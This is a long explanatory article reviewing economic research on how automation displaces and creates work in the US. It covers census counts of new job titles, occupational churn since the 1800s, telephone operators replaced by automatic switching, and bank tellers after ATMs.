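In a 2026 paper, Autor and the same three colleagues used a better method to count workers doing new work. They drew on the confidential answers that about 18 million workers gave to the American Community Survey, an annual Census Bureau survey, in 2011 and from 2014 to 2023. Software matched each worker's description of their job to the index title in the same occupation with the most similar spelling. The worker counted as doing new work if that title had entered the index since 1970 and the match was close enough. Poor matches to new titles counted as old work.

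The direct count put 18.3 percent of workers in titles added since 1970. Lin's method gave 32.8 percent for the same titles. The gap was widest in sales, where Lin's method gave 45 percent and the direct count gave 7 percent. For technicians, both methods gave almost exactly 39 percent. In health services, the direct count was higher, at 54 percent compared with 43 percent.

Lin's method overestimates partly because it gives a new title its full share of workers as soon as the title enters the index, although most new jobs start small and take years to grow. But the direct count is probably too low, because someone who sells cloud computing and gives their job as "sales" is counted under an old title.

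The direct count suggests that the 60 percent figure is too high. The count cannot be extended back to 1940 because the Bureau changed its occupation codes too much between 1970 and 1980, but the figure can be roughly corrected. If Lin's method overstates all titles added since 1940 by the same proportion as those added since 1970, the figure falls to about 33 percent. If it overstates only the titles added since 1970, the figure falls to about 45 percent. Either would still be a large share of employment, though less than half.

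The direct counts also give a rough idea of whether new work is appearing more slowly. In 1950, 7.2 percent of workers were in titles added in the previous two decades, or 3.6 percent per decade. The 18.3 percent in titles added since 1970 covers about five decades, or 3.7 percent per decade. The authors warn against reading much into this comparison, because employment in a new title does not grow at a steady rate. Still, the figures don't support the idea that new work is appearing faster than it used to.

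### The last fifteen to twenty years

Estimates for single periods come closer to the claim about jobs less than fifteen years old. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) calculated such estimates from the data behind the 2024 paper and presented them alongside Lin's. Both sets use Lin's method but different lists of new titles.

| Titles added in | Employment measured in | Share, Esposito and Zhang | Share, Lin |
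|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 1940 | 9.7% | – |
| 1940s | 1950 | 26.7% | – |
| 1970s | 1980 | – | 8.5% |
| 1980s | 1990 | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| 1990s | 2000 | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| 2000–2018 | 2018 | 9.9% | – |

The swings between decades partly reflect how the Bureau maintained the index. It reorganised the index in the 1940s, which inflates the 26.7 percent figure and probably the 60 percent figure, since that also includes titles from that decade. It made few updates in 1990 and 2010, so many new titles did not appear until the next edition. This may be why the two sources differ sharply for the 1980s and 1990s separately but much less for the two decades combined.

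The estimate for titles added between 2000 and 2018 is about 10 percent of labour input. This is probably too high, because Lin's method is least reliable for recent titles. For 1940, it gives a figure of 9.7 percent of employment in titles from the previous decade, while the 2024 paper found 2.6 percent by directly matching workers' answers.

The 2026 paper does not directly report how many workers hold titles added between 2000 and 2018, but their share can be estimated from its pay figures. The average pay gap for all new titles is the average of the gaps for each period's titles, weighted by the number of workers in them. The same is true of technology-linked titles taken separately. Solving for the weights puts about 28 percent of workers with new titles, or about 5 percent of all workers, in titles added between 2000 and 2018.

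About 19 in 20 workers have job titles that were in the census index by 2000. The remaining 1 in 20 is still far more than the 0.4 percent of jobs in the four recent computing occupations on the official list, so most new work is counted within older occupations. Nail technicians, for example, are counted among "miscellaneous personal appearance workers".

The latest edition of the index used in these studies is from 2018, so the studies do not include titles that became common later, such as those that came with generative AI. By 2026, the oldest titles in the 2000–2018 group were well over fifteen years old.

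### What new work pays

Between 2011 and 2023, workers with job titles added to the census since 1970 earned about 17 percent (15.6 log points) more than workers with older titles, mostly because new titles are more common in well-paid occupations. Among people in the same occupation, the gap was about 2.7 percent. It fell to about 1.8 percent when Autor and colleagues also compared workers of similar age, education and background in the same industry and county.

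The pay premium was much larger for new titles linked to technology than for other new titles. The researchers used an AI model, GPT-4o, to identify titles whose appearance was linked to technology, such as wind turbine erector and database administrator. They checked a sample of 100 labels by hand and agreed with 95. About a third of workers in new titles held technology-linked ones. With full controls, these titles paid 3.8 log points more than older titles, compared with 1.0 for other new titles.

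The gap also depends on when a title entered the index (its vintage). The table's "similar workers" columns compare people with the same personal characteristics in the same occupation, industry and county. All figures are in log points, relative to titles that existed before 1970.

| Titles added in | Technology-linked, all workers | Technology-linked, similar workers | Other new titles, all workers | Other new titles, similar workers |
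|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 69.7 | 9.1 | −10.4 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | 50.6 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1970–1980 | 20.5 | 0.2 | 15.9 | −1.3 |

Before any adjustment, workers in the newest technology-linked titles earned about twice as much as workers in old titles. This is the best evidence in the census data that new jobs pay well. But workers in the other recent titles earned about 10 percent less than those in old titles, and they outnumbered the workers in technology-linked titles by more than two to one. The pay gaps imply that technology-linked titles from 2000–2018 account for about 1.6 percent of all workers. Some of these workers have ordinary pay, since the doubling is an average.

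The researchers think the premium exists because few people have the skills a new job needs, and that it fades as others learn them. The table fits this explanation, since the gap among similar workers is smaller for older titles of both kinds. But all the pay data come from the same dozen years, and nobody followed a title as it aged, so titles from the 1970s may never have paid a premium. The researchers reply that there is no obvious reason why newer titles of both kinds would have started out better paid than older ones did, which is reasonable but not conclusive.

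### Who gets the jobs

People with more education are more likely to do new work. Workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold a new title than high school graduates in the same occupation, industry and county. The average likelihood was 18.3 percent. Women were 1.1 points more likely than men, and self-employed people were 3 points less likely than employees. Workers aged 55 to 64 were 0.8 points less likely than those under 30.

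The age gap is small, and it exists only within occupations. When the researchers did not hold occupation constant, the under-30s were slightly less likely than older workers to be in new work. The type of new work matters more, and it differs by education. Since 1970, workers with four years of college have found new work overwhelmingly in professional and managerial jobs. For workers with less education, health and personal services have overtaken the production and clerical jobs that provided more than 40 percent of their new work in the 1940s.

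The pay premium for new work did not come only from high earners moving into new job titles. Employers may give new jobs to unusually able people who would have earned more in any job, and education and age do not capture all of that ability. To test this, Autor and colleagues linked the records of 1.8 million people across the 1940 and 1950 censuses. People in new work in 1950 earned 3.6 log points more than similar workers, and 3.4 log points more when the researchers also accounted for what each person had earned in 1940.

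They also found that people who had been in new work in 1940 earned about 1 log point more in 1950, whether or not they were still in it, which could mean that they had learned something valuable. Adjusting for their 1940 pay reduced the gap to 0.7 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Of the people in new work in 1940, 19 percent were in new work again ten years later, compared with 7 percent of everyone else, and many had moved to a different new title. The researchers see this as a sign of lasting expertise, but it would also happen if some people were quicker than others to take up new things. Adjusting for 1940 pay can't rule that out for people whose talents had not yet affected their pay.

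Evidence from the Second World War shows that demand can draw people into new work. The US government paid for large factories to produce war goods. By 1950, the share of workers in new job titles was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties that received one of these factories than in comparable counties, although there had been no difference in 1940. Much of the increase seems to have come from people who already lived there. Workers living in those counties in 1940 were 0.4 percentage points more likely than similar workers elsewhere to be in new work in 1950, when the average was about 6 percent.

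The factories show that people can get new work without seeking it out, but they don't show how much that work raised their pay. Even if the whole 1.8-point premium were a reward for new skills, it would offset only a small part of the nearly 10 points of earnings growth that displaced workers lost in the Goldman Sachs research.

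## The rise and fall of US occupations since 1880

The census index of job titles shows new work appearing but not old work disappearing. Censuses also count the workers in each occupation, and comparing those counts over time shows which occupations grew and which shrank. The mix of American jobs changed fastest in the middle of the twentieth century and unusually slowly from 1990 until shortly before the pandemic.

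### Measuring occupational churn

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, sorted workers aged 18 to 64 into 20 broad groups of occupations. They calculated each group's share of employment at the start and end of a decade, took the size of the change regardless of its direction, and added up the changes for all the groups. They call the total occupational churn:

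churn = Σ |share at end − share at start|

An imaginary economy with three occupations shows how this works.

| Occupation | Share at start | Share ten years later | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Factory workers | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Clerks | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 20 points |

Churn here is 20 percentage points. Gains in some groups' shares equal losses in others', so half of the churn, 10 points, is the net shift of employment from shrinking groups to growing ones. This could have happened without anyone changing jobs, if the farmers retired and school-leavers became clerks.

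Churn depends only on each occupation's share of jobs, so it is unaffected by the total number of jobs. If this economy grew from 100 jobs to 150, there would be 60 farmers instead of 50, even though their share had fallen. If it shrank to 80 jobs, there would be only 32 farmers, and the 4 extra clerks would not make up for the 18 lost farming jobs. Churn is 20 points in both cases, so other evidence is needed to tell whether job creation kept up with job destruction.

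### From farms to offices

In 1880 more than 40 percent of American workers were farmers or farm labourers. Their share fell by about 4 points a decade and reached about 3 percent by 1970. Blue-collar work, which includes manufacturing, construction, transport and repair, stayed at around 40 percent until 1960 and then fell to 20 percent by 2010. Professional work, including management, grew from less than 10 percent of jobs in 1880 to about 45 percent in 2024. Since 1970 its growth has fully offset the decline in blue-collar work, both in number of jobs and in share.

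The decades from 1940 to 1970 had the most churn. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, and the share in transport occupations fell from 15 to 8 percent as traffic moved from railways to roads. Clerical and professional jobs grew quickly. Deming and colleagues also found more churn between 1880 and 1900 than in any decade of the computer age, but they had no data for 1890, so they were comparing twenty years of change with ten.

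The 1990s and 2010s were among the calmest decades since 1880, and the 2000s were not much more turbulent. Deming and his co-authors describe 1990 to 2017 as the most stable period in the history of the US labour market. One reason is that the largest shift, the move out of farming, was over. An occupation with 3 percent of jobs can lose at most 3 percentage points, so farming could no longer add much to churn.

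Some occupations still shrank drastically while churn across the economy was low. Secretaries, typists and similar office staff held 5.8 percent of jobs in 1990 and 2.2 percent in 2024. The share held by financial, billing and information clerks fell from 2 to 1.1 percent.

### Four changes since 2010

Deming and his co-authors describe four recent changes that suggest the calm may have ended.

- **Pay:** In the 2000s employment grew in low-paid and high-paid occupations and shrank in between. From 2016 to 2022 the low-paid and middle-paid groups each lost about 2 points of employment, while high-paid occupations gained slightly more than 4.
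- **Low-paid services:** Jobs such as cleaning, food service and hairdressing stopped gaining share in the early 2010s. The researchers think rising wages for this work are a more direct cause than technology.
- **Technical work:** Science, technology, engineering and mathematics occupations grew from 6.5 percent of jobs in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024. Computing accounted for about 60 percent of the increase.
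- **Retail sales:** Sales jobs in shops fell from 7.5 percent of employment in 2013 to 5.7 percent in 2023.

The study's abstract reports that retail sales employment "declined by 25 percent", but this is the fall in its share of all jobs. The number of retail sales workers fell by 850,000, or roughly a tenth, while the economy added more than 19 million jobs. Over the same decade, the number of stockers and order fillers, many of them in online retailers' warehouses, rose from 1.8 million to more than 2.8 million. That increase is larger than the loss of sales jobs, though the same people did not necessarily move from one to the other.

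Online shopping is a plausible cause of the decline in sales jobs. Output per hour in retail has recently grown by 4 to 5 percent a year, about twice the average for all sectors, and the decline began before the pandemic. According to the study, there is only suggestive evidence that AI contributed through product recommendations and stock management.

Occupational churn was very low between 2010 and 2019, but over the longer period from 2010 to 2022 it was higher than in any decade since the 1970s. Part of the increase comes from measuring over twelve years instead of nine, and the extra three include the pandemic. Deming and his co-authors leave open whether the faster pace will last.

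### An earlier study of churn since 1850

*False Alarmism* (2017), by Robert Atkinson and John Wu, had already concluded that churn was at a historic low. It used the same census records but went back to 1850 and compared detailed occupations instead of 20 broad groups. Its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), is a think tank that favours faster innovation, and MIT Technology Review described it as supported by the tech industry.

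They also calculated churn differently. For each occupation, they compared the number of jobs at the end of the decade with the number it would have had if it had grown as fast as total employment. They added up the gaps and divided by total employment at the start of the decade. If the three-occupation economy grew from 100 jobs to 140, farmers would have 56 jobs instead of 70, and clerks would have 42 instead of 28. The two gaps of 14 jobs, divided by the original 100, give churn of 28 percent, compared with 20 points under the other method.

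The result always equals churn in shares multiplied by the growth in total employment, here a factor of 1.4. This makes periods of rapid growth look more turbulent, including the nineteenth century, when the labour force grew by more than 40 percent a decade.

Atkinson and Wu's second measure leaves out occupations that grew more slowly than average but did not lose jobs. In the example, it would drop the farmers, who gained 6 jobs, and churn would halve to 14 percent. The actual figures also halved, from 60 to 30 percent in the 1850s and from 22 to 11 percent between 1880 and 1900. Hardly any occupations can have lost jobs in those years, because the population was growing so fast that even trades shrinking as a share of employment needed more people.

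Official lists of occupations changed over the period, so Atkinson and Wu repeated the analysis with the 1950 and 2010 lists. The table gives results from their first measure.

| Period | 1950 list | 2010 list |
|---|---|---|
| 1850s | 60% | – |
| 1960s | more than 25% | 46% |
| 2000s | 14% | 18% |
| 2010–2015 | 6% | 10% |

The 1950 list understates churn in recent decades because it has no separate categories for most computing jobs. Churn also falls with the 2010 list, so outdated categories do not fully explain the decline. But the record low for 2010–2015 is doubtful because it covers only five years. If the same changes had continued at the same pace for another five years, churn for the decade would have been about 20 percent on the 2010 list, slightly more than in the 2000s.

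Both studies find that the middle of the twentieth century was turbulent and the years after 2000 were calm. Atkinson and Wu's most turbulent decades, the 1850s and 1860s, came before Deming's data begin. Deming and his co-authors rank the 1990s among the calmest decades, but Atkinson and Wu, using the 2010 list, found that shrinking occupations lost more jobs in the 1960s, 1970s and 1990s than in other decades. Detailed occupational categories show moves within a broad group, such as from one kind of factory work to another, but they are also more sensitive to changes in how the Census Bureau codes jobs. The Bureau introduced a new coding scheme in 2000, so some of the churn in the 1990s may not be real.

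Atkinson and Wu also tried to separate the effects of technology from other causes by judging, for each occupation, whether an innovation had created or removed the jobs. They attributed the first 7,000 car-repair jobs, in the 1910s, to technology, but attributed later growth in car repair to rising incomes and the spread of suburbs. For the 2000s, they assumed that trade caused half of the losses in manufacturing occupations.

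By this count, technology removed more jobs than it directly created in every decade from 1850 to 2010. It created 83 jobs for every 100 it removed in the 1950s, the best decade, and 33 in the 2000s. The ratios depend heavily on the researchers' judgement, since counting all car mechanics as a product of the car would have raised them. The researchers argue that employment grew anyway because people spent the gains from higher productivity on other things. In the 1960s, four occupations, none of them new, provided 56 percent of net job growth: building cleaners, freight and stock movers, maids and secretaries.

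### Displacement and reinstatement since 1947

Neither study of churn measures how much work machines took over from people. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated this indirectly from the amount that industries paid their workers. They measured demand for labour as total wages per head of population and divided its growth into four parts:

1. Rising productivity increases demand for labour in general.
2. Spending shifts towards industries that pay more, or less, of their income to workers.
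3. Labour becomes dearer or cheaper compared with machinery, so firms adjust how much of each they use.
4. People gain or lose tasks.

The first three can be calculated from data on output, wages and the cost of capital, and an assumption about how easily firms swap labour for machinery. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the remainder to changes in tasks. Suppose workers in an industry receive 60 percent of its income, and changes in wages and machinery costs should raise that to 61 percent over five years. If workers actually receive 57 percent at the end of that period, the 4-point shortfall counts as displacement, and if they receive 63 percent, the extra 2 points count as reinstatement.

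This gives only the net change for each industry. To estimate the two effects separately, Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed that in any five-year period an industry either automated tasks or created new ones, but not both. They added up the losses across industries to get displacement and the gains to get reinstatement. If an industry did both, the method counts only the difference, so it probably underestimates both effects.

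| Effect on demand for labour, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Net effect of changes in tasks | −0.01% | −0.35% |

For forty years after the war, new tasks made up for almost all the work that machines took over. Over the next thirty years they made up for only half, and the shortfall reduced demand for labour by 0.35 percent a year, or about 10 percent in total. Total wages per head still grew because rising productivity added about 1.5 percent a year, down from about 2.4 percent in the earlier period.

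Displacement is estimated as part of a remainder, so it includes anything else that reduces workers' share of an industry's income. If firms gained market power and kept more of their income as profit, the method would count that as automation. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that tasks shifted further against labour in industries with more robots and routine work, and towards it in industries with more new job titles. This supports their interpretation but does not show that their estimates are the right size.

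By these estimates, people gained tasks about as fast as they lost them from 1947 to 1987, even though those years include the most turbulent period in Deming's data. Displacement then ran at twice the rate of reinstatement from 1987 to 2017, when the mix of occupations was unusually stable. Low churn is therefore poor evidence that machines were taking over little work, although Atkinson and Wu used it that way. An industry can replace workers with machines and pay out less of its income in wages without much change in the country's mix of occupations.

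### Jobs in new firms

New jobs may also appear in different firms from those cutting jobs. Esposito and Zhang used Census Bureau data on firm age to compare employers that existed before 1978 with those that first hired someone in 1978 or later. Each firm stayed in the same group as it aged.

Between 1978 and 1998, as computers spread through American workplaces, employment in the newer firms rose from 2.55 million to 45.68 million, while the older firms lost 5.69 million jobs, about 8 percent of their total. By 1998 the newer firms had 42 percent of all payroll jobs.

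Jobs at new firms lasted reasonably well. Five years after starting, firms founded in the same year still had about 80 percent of their combined initial employment, even though many had closed. Between 1982 and 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of almost a million a year.

This is good evidence that counting jobs only at established employers misses most job creation, but much weaker evidence about technology. The older group could not gain members, so closures would tend to shrink it even without new technology. Many new firms are restaurants and shops that do familiar work and take customers from older ones.

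Esposito and Zhang compared 84 industries by how closely automation patents matched their workers' tasks. By 1982, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to these patents was associated with a shortfall in jobs at older firms equal to 5 percent of the industry's 1978 employment, and a gain at newer firms of less than 1 percent. By 1998, the shortfall had grown to 9.4 percent and the gain to 5.9 percent, which would mean that new firms had offset about three-fifths of the shortfall.

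Only the early shortfall is precisely estimated. The standard error of the 1998 gain is 7.2 points, larger than the gain, and even the 1998 shortfall could be due to chance. The data are consistent with automation cutting jobs at old firms first and new firms replacing them later, but also with no replacement at all. Both researchers work for micro1, an AI company that recruits people to train and evaluate models, so their employer has an interest in the idea that AI's new jobs are merely slow to appear.

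### Whether creation kept pace with destruction

Over the long run, job creation has kept pace with job destruction, though not in every decade. Deming and colleagues note that a substantially larger share of Americans is in work now than in 1964, when President Lyndon Johnson set up a commission on automation. But the United States had slightly fewer payroll jobs in January 2010 than in January 2000, although its population had grown by nearly a tenth. Too few new jobs appeared, in large part because of a deep recession. Losses in shrinking occupations, measured on the 1950 list, came to 4.1 percent of jobs that decade, below the twentieth-century average of 5.9 percent.

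Censuses taken ten years apart can also miss the worst of a slump. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, but comparing the 1930 and 1940 censuses does not show this.

The record is worse when measured by demand for labour rather than the number of jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks kept pace with automation until about 1987 and then fell well behind. Employment could keep growing because productivity and population grew, but workers received a smaller share of what the economy produced.

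Esposito and Zhang compare new and lost work more directly. They estimate that job titles added between 1990 and 2018 provided 1.09 times as much work as other occupations lost by growing more slowly than total employment, and 2.92 times as much as shrinking occupations actually lost. But these figures rely on Lin's method, which gave nearly twice as many workers in titles added since 1970 as a direct count did. If it overstates work in the newer titles by as much, the ratios fall to about 0.6 and 1.6. New work would then have replaced the jobs that disappeared outright, but not all the work that occupations lost by growing slowly.

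The rest of the growth came from more people doing existing kinds of work. In the 1960s alone, the country added 885,000 janitors and 700,000 nursing aides. A forecaster who counted only the jobs that machines would remove therefore missed this growth as well as the occupations nobody had thought of.

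## Telephone operators and automatic switching, 1920 to 1940

Economists have traced what happened to American telephone operators who lost their jobs to machines, and whether younger people in the same towns found other work. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T went city by city installing machines that connected local calls without an operator. By 1940, the machines served more than half of its telephones.

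### What operators did

Early telephones had no dial, so callers asked an operator at the local exchange for a number, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In large cities she usually passed the call to a second operator, who rang the other person and completed the connection. At busy times the first operator might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour and the second 800 to 1,000, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), a study of why AT&T automated so slowly.

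*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), by the same two economists, examines what happened to the women who worked as operators. By the early 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and about half of its workers were operators. Most were young, white and American-born, and AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. The study therefore focuses on white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, and its findings about young women apply only to that group.

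About 4 percent of these young women who had jobs in 1920 were operators. Because up to 40 percent of operators left each year, many more women held the job at some point than at any one time. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that about 14 percent of those born around 1900 were operators at some point. The work was tiring, but it paid about as well as typing and better than factory work.

### Replacing operators city by city

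With a dial telephone, callers made their own connections. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until the two lines were connected. A city could change over in a few minutes, after two or three years of preparation. The company then needed operators for few local calls, though it still needed them for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1932) gives figures for one exchange that changed over to automatic switching in about 1927. It had 288 operators in 1925, including 74 trainees, and 124 in 1930, although local calls had risen by 19 percent. The number of men installing and maintaining equipment rose from 13 to 25, which made up for only a small fraction of the lost operators' jobs.

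Similar cities often switched to dial telephones many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got them in December 1924, but Lowell, a comparable manufacturing town ten miles away, did not get them until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used these differences in timing to estimate the effects of automation. They dated the changeovers from company records and local newspapers, then studied 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people, where a single changeover usually covered everyone. By 1940, 261 of these cities had changed over. The researchers compared the change in each one with the change over the same years in cities that still had manual switchboards. Because AT&T tended to convert larger cities first, Feigenbaum and Gross also allowed for different trends in cities of different sizes.

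After a city changed over to automatic switching, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. Nearly 2 percent of all young women's jobs in the city disappeared permanently.

National totals, also from the census, hid much of this loss.

| Telephone operators | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the telephone industry | 73,000 | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |
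| Of these, white, American-born women aged 16–25 | 52,000 | 92,000 | 108,000 | 42,000 |
| On other employers' switchboards | 2,000 | 6,000 | 23,000 | 41,000 |

The telephone industry had more operators in 1940 than in 1920, because Americans were making many more calls and much of the country still had manual switchboards. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated that AT&T's operating companies would have needed 69,421 more operators in 1930 if each had handled only as many calls as in 1921. But the number of young women in the job fell by about 60 percent during the 1930s. The operators who remained were older and did more complicated work.

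### What happened to the women already in the job

Historians have trouble following women from one census to the next because most changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their relatives' pages. They followed about 27,000 operators for ten years, from 1920 to 1930 or from 1930 to 1940. They compared operators in cities that adopted automatic switching with operators elsewhere, and compared both groups with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

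Where switchboards stayed manual, only about a quarter of operators were still in the job ten years later. A change to automatic switching reduced that share by 8 percentage points, or about a third. The effect was largest for women over 25 at the start. Around 40 percent of them would otherwise have stayed, and the change reduced that share by 12 to 14 points.

Many of these older women stopped working. They were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job than operators of the same age in other cities, a difference that accounts for more than half of those the machines displaced. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain. Few operators of any age moved to other telephone industry jobs or to private switchboards, but some, especially older ones, moved to another city.

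Those who kept working tended to end up in worse-paid occupations. Census-takers did not ask about pay until 1940, so the researchers assigned each occupation the median earnings of the women in it that year. By this measure, former operators from cities that automated were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than those of operators from other cities. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation. In cities that kept their switchboards, operators were in occupations that paid about 8 percent more than those of similar women, and automation removed roughly 70 percent of that advantage. The true loss may have been larger, since the measure overstates the pay of women who earned less than was typical for their new occupation.

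Feigenbaum and Gross also cite a 1933 report by the US Department of Labor's Women's Bureau, which surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops, offices or on private switchboards. The other 27 had done neither. Many of the women had spent time unemployed, and many earned less than before.

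### The young women who came after them

Women who reached working age after a changeover to automatic switching were about as likely to have a job as those before them, at about 40 percent, even though the share of all young women who were operators fell by 0.66 percentage points. The later group was also no more likely to stay in school or marry. The employment estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so employment could have fallen by as much as operator jobs did, though this is unlikely.

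The next table shows which jobs took the place of telephone operating. Each figure is the percentage-point change in an occupation's share of young working women after a changeover to automatic switching.

| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Sales clerks | +0.18 | −0.02 |
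| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Office machine operators | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Other office clerks | −0.21 | −0.31 |

Only the increases in restaurant work, and in typing and secretarial work among the older group, are clearly larger than chance would explain. Secretarial work paid about the same as operating a switchboard, but restaurant work paid less. The average pay of the occupations that 16- to 20-year-olds worked in fell by about 2 percent, but did not clearly change for those aged 21 to 25. Automation therefore harmed the youngest workers somewhat, even though it did not reduce their employment.

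### Why the two groups fared differently

Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the difference mainly to skills. A woman who had worked at a switchboard for ten years had skills that were of little use outside a telephone company, and most cities had only one such company. A girl still at school when the machines arrived could learn to type instead.

Older operators also had more to lose. Most 18-year-old operators would have left within a few years anyway, so a changeover often only made them leave sooner. Operating was one of the few jobs in which a woman could have a long career, and those who had stayed past 25 were the most likely to want one. The pattern was similar in the areas hit by Chinese imports in the 2000s, where new workers filled the new jobs and many displaced workers never recovered.

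Employment among young women held up after a changeover only if other employers were hiring them. It fell in cities that had suffered the worst slumps at the start of the Great Depression, and in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, where most employers hired men.

### How much of the replacement work was new

Feigenbaum and Gross examined why other employers hired more young women. Lower wages might have encouraged the hiring, but they found no clear fall in pay. They could not rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction. They also found no sign that young white women had pushed other groups out of these jobs. Cheaper telephone service can't explain the hiring either, because telephone companies usually raised their charges after a changeover.

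They conclude that employers found new uses for workers the telephone company no longer needed. Most of the extra typing and secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed typists or secretaries before. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. "Medical stenographer" was a new job title in this period, though stenography was an old occupation.

This supports Acemoglu and Restrepo's idea of reinstatement, but only indirectly, because the census does not record tasks. The definition of new work here is also broader than in the studies of the census index of titles. If a law firm was the first in its city to employ a secretary, that job would count as new work, even if law firms elsewhere had employed secretaries for years.

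Even by this definition, most of the replacement work was not new. The growth in typing and secretarial jobs equaled about a third of the operator jobs lost, and some of it was in industries that already employed secretaries. Restaurant work grew more but did not spread into new industries in the same way. The young women who would have become operators mostly went into occupations that were already familiar in 1920.

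### Why AT&T took until 1978

Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented an automatic switch in 1889, and a small independent company was using one commercially by 1892. AT&T did not install its first until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in 1978.

AT&T tested early automatic switching machines in the early 1900s and found that they neither saved much money nor improved the service. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that better machines were only part of what the company needed, because so much of its business depended on operators. Operators timed calls, wrote the tickets used for billing and helped callers who had the wrong number. Automation required new telephones, directories and exchange equipment, and the company had to teach its customers to dial. AT&T also had to add letters to the dial, which had only numbers,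 because callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits.

The researchers use a simple model to show how this could delay automation. Suppose automating call switching saves *s* on each unit of service, but using machines for switching while people still do the related tasks adds a cost of *m*. If *m* is greater than *s*, automating switching alone loses money however cheap the machines are. The company can avoid the extra cost by changing everything at once, but this pays only if the total saving covers the cost of all the new equipment.

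This helps explain the thirty years before AT&T began automating. The pace over the next sixty years depended more on the size of towns. A network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is 4,950 for 100 subscribers and more than a billion for 45,000. Manual service therefore became much harder to run as a city grew, and machines saved far more in large cities than in small towns. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the data had at least some dial service, compared with 31 percent of those ranked from 101 to 500 and 7 percent of smaller places. The Depression and wartime copper shortages also slowed the work, but not for long enough to explain the delay.

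AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which might have weakened its incentive to cut costs. However, it could use spending on new equipment to justify higher charges. Automation was also just as slow under state-run telephone services, taking from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. None of the three telephone systems had much competition, so the comparison does not show whether competition would have made automation faster.

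### How forecasts fared

Forecasts of gross job loss were roughly right. In 1917 AT&T's engineers expected automatic switching to reduce the number of operators needed in large cities by 70 to 80 percent. In 1932 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that full conversion would eliminate about two-thirds of operators' jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross later found that conversion in smaller cities cut the number of operators of all ages by nearly half, and the number of young operators by more. The forecasts were somewhat high for the workforce as a whole, but correct that most young women's switchboard jobs would disappear.

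In most cities, young women did not face the lasting unemployment that those figures might have suggested. Other jobs appeared, but many of the older operators still left work or moved into lower-paid occupations, so it would also have been wrong to predict that new jobs would prevent all hardship.

The date of full mechanisation was harder to predict, because a machine that works in one city may take decades to reach the rest. Speakers at congressional hearings in 1940 warned that telephone service would be completely mechanised within a few years, but it took another 38 years. By the late 1940s AT&T had more than 350,000 operators, according to ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an online history of the job. That was more than twice as many as the census had counted in the whole telephone industry in 1940.

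## Bank tellers and cash machines

People who doubt forecasts of job loss usually cite bank tellers as an example. Automated teller machines (ATMs) arrived in the United States in 1969 and took over one of the tellers' most common tasks, handing out cash. MX, a financial technology company, cites a 1973 New York Times article in which experts expected the machines to replace up to 75 percent of tellers. Yet the country had more tellers in 2010 than in 1980, though their number has fallen by more than a third since 2010.

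### Fewer staff in more branches

The usual explanation comes from James Bessen, an economist at Boston University. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), he argued that ATMs made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. In the average urban market, the number of tellers needed to run a branch fell from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent.

On Bessen's figures, 100 urban branches with 20 tellers each would start with 2,000 tellers. Cutting each branch to 13 tellers would remove 700 jobs, and opening 43 more branches of the new size would add back 559, or about four-fifths of the jobs lost. The total would fall by 7 percent, to 1,859. Banks would have needed 54 percent more branches to make up for all the lost jobs.

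The national total held up slightly better. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, put it at 500,000 tellers in 1980 and about 550,000 in 2010, though their share of all jobs fell because the labour force grew faster. In a talk with the same title, Autor said that there were about 250,000 tellers in 1970, and that 100,000 of the half million at the time of the talk had been added since 2000. His figures suggest that the number doubled in the 1970s, fell by perhaps a fifth between 1980 and 2000, and then recovered.

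ATMs can't explain the doubling, because very few existed in 1980. The figures below come from the Federal Reserve's *Households' Access to and Use of Electronic Banking, 1989-2007*.

| | 1980 | 1988 | 1995 | 2000 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATMs | 19,000 | 72,000 | 123,000 | 273,000 | 415,000 |
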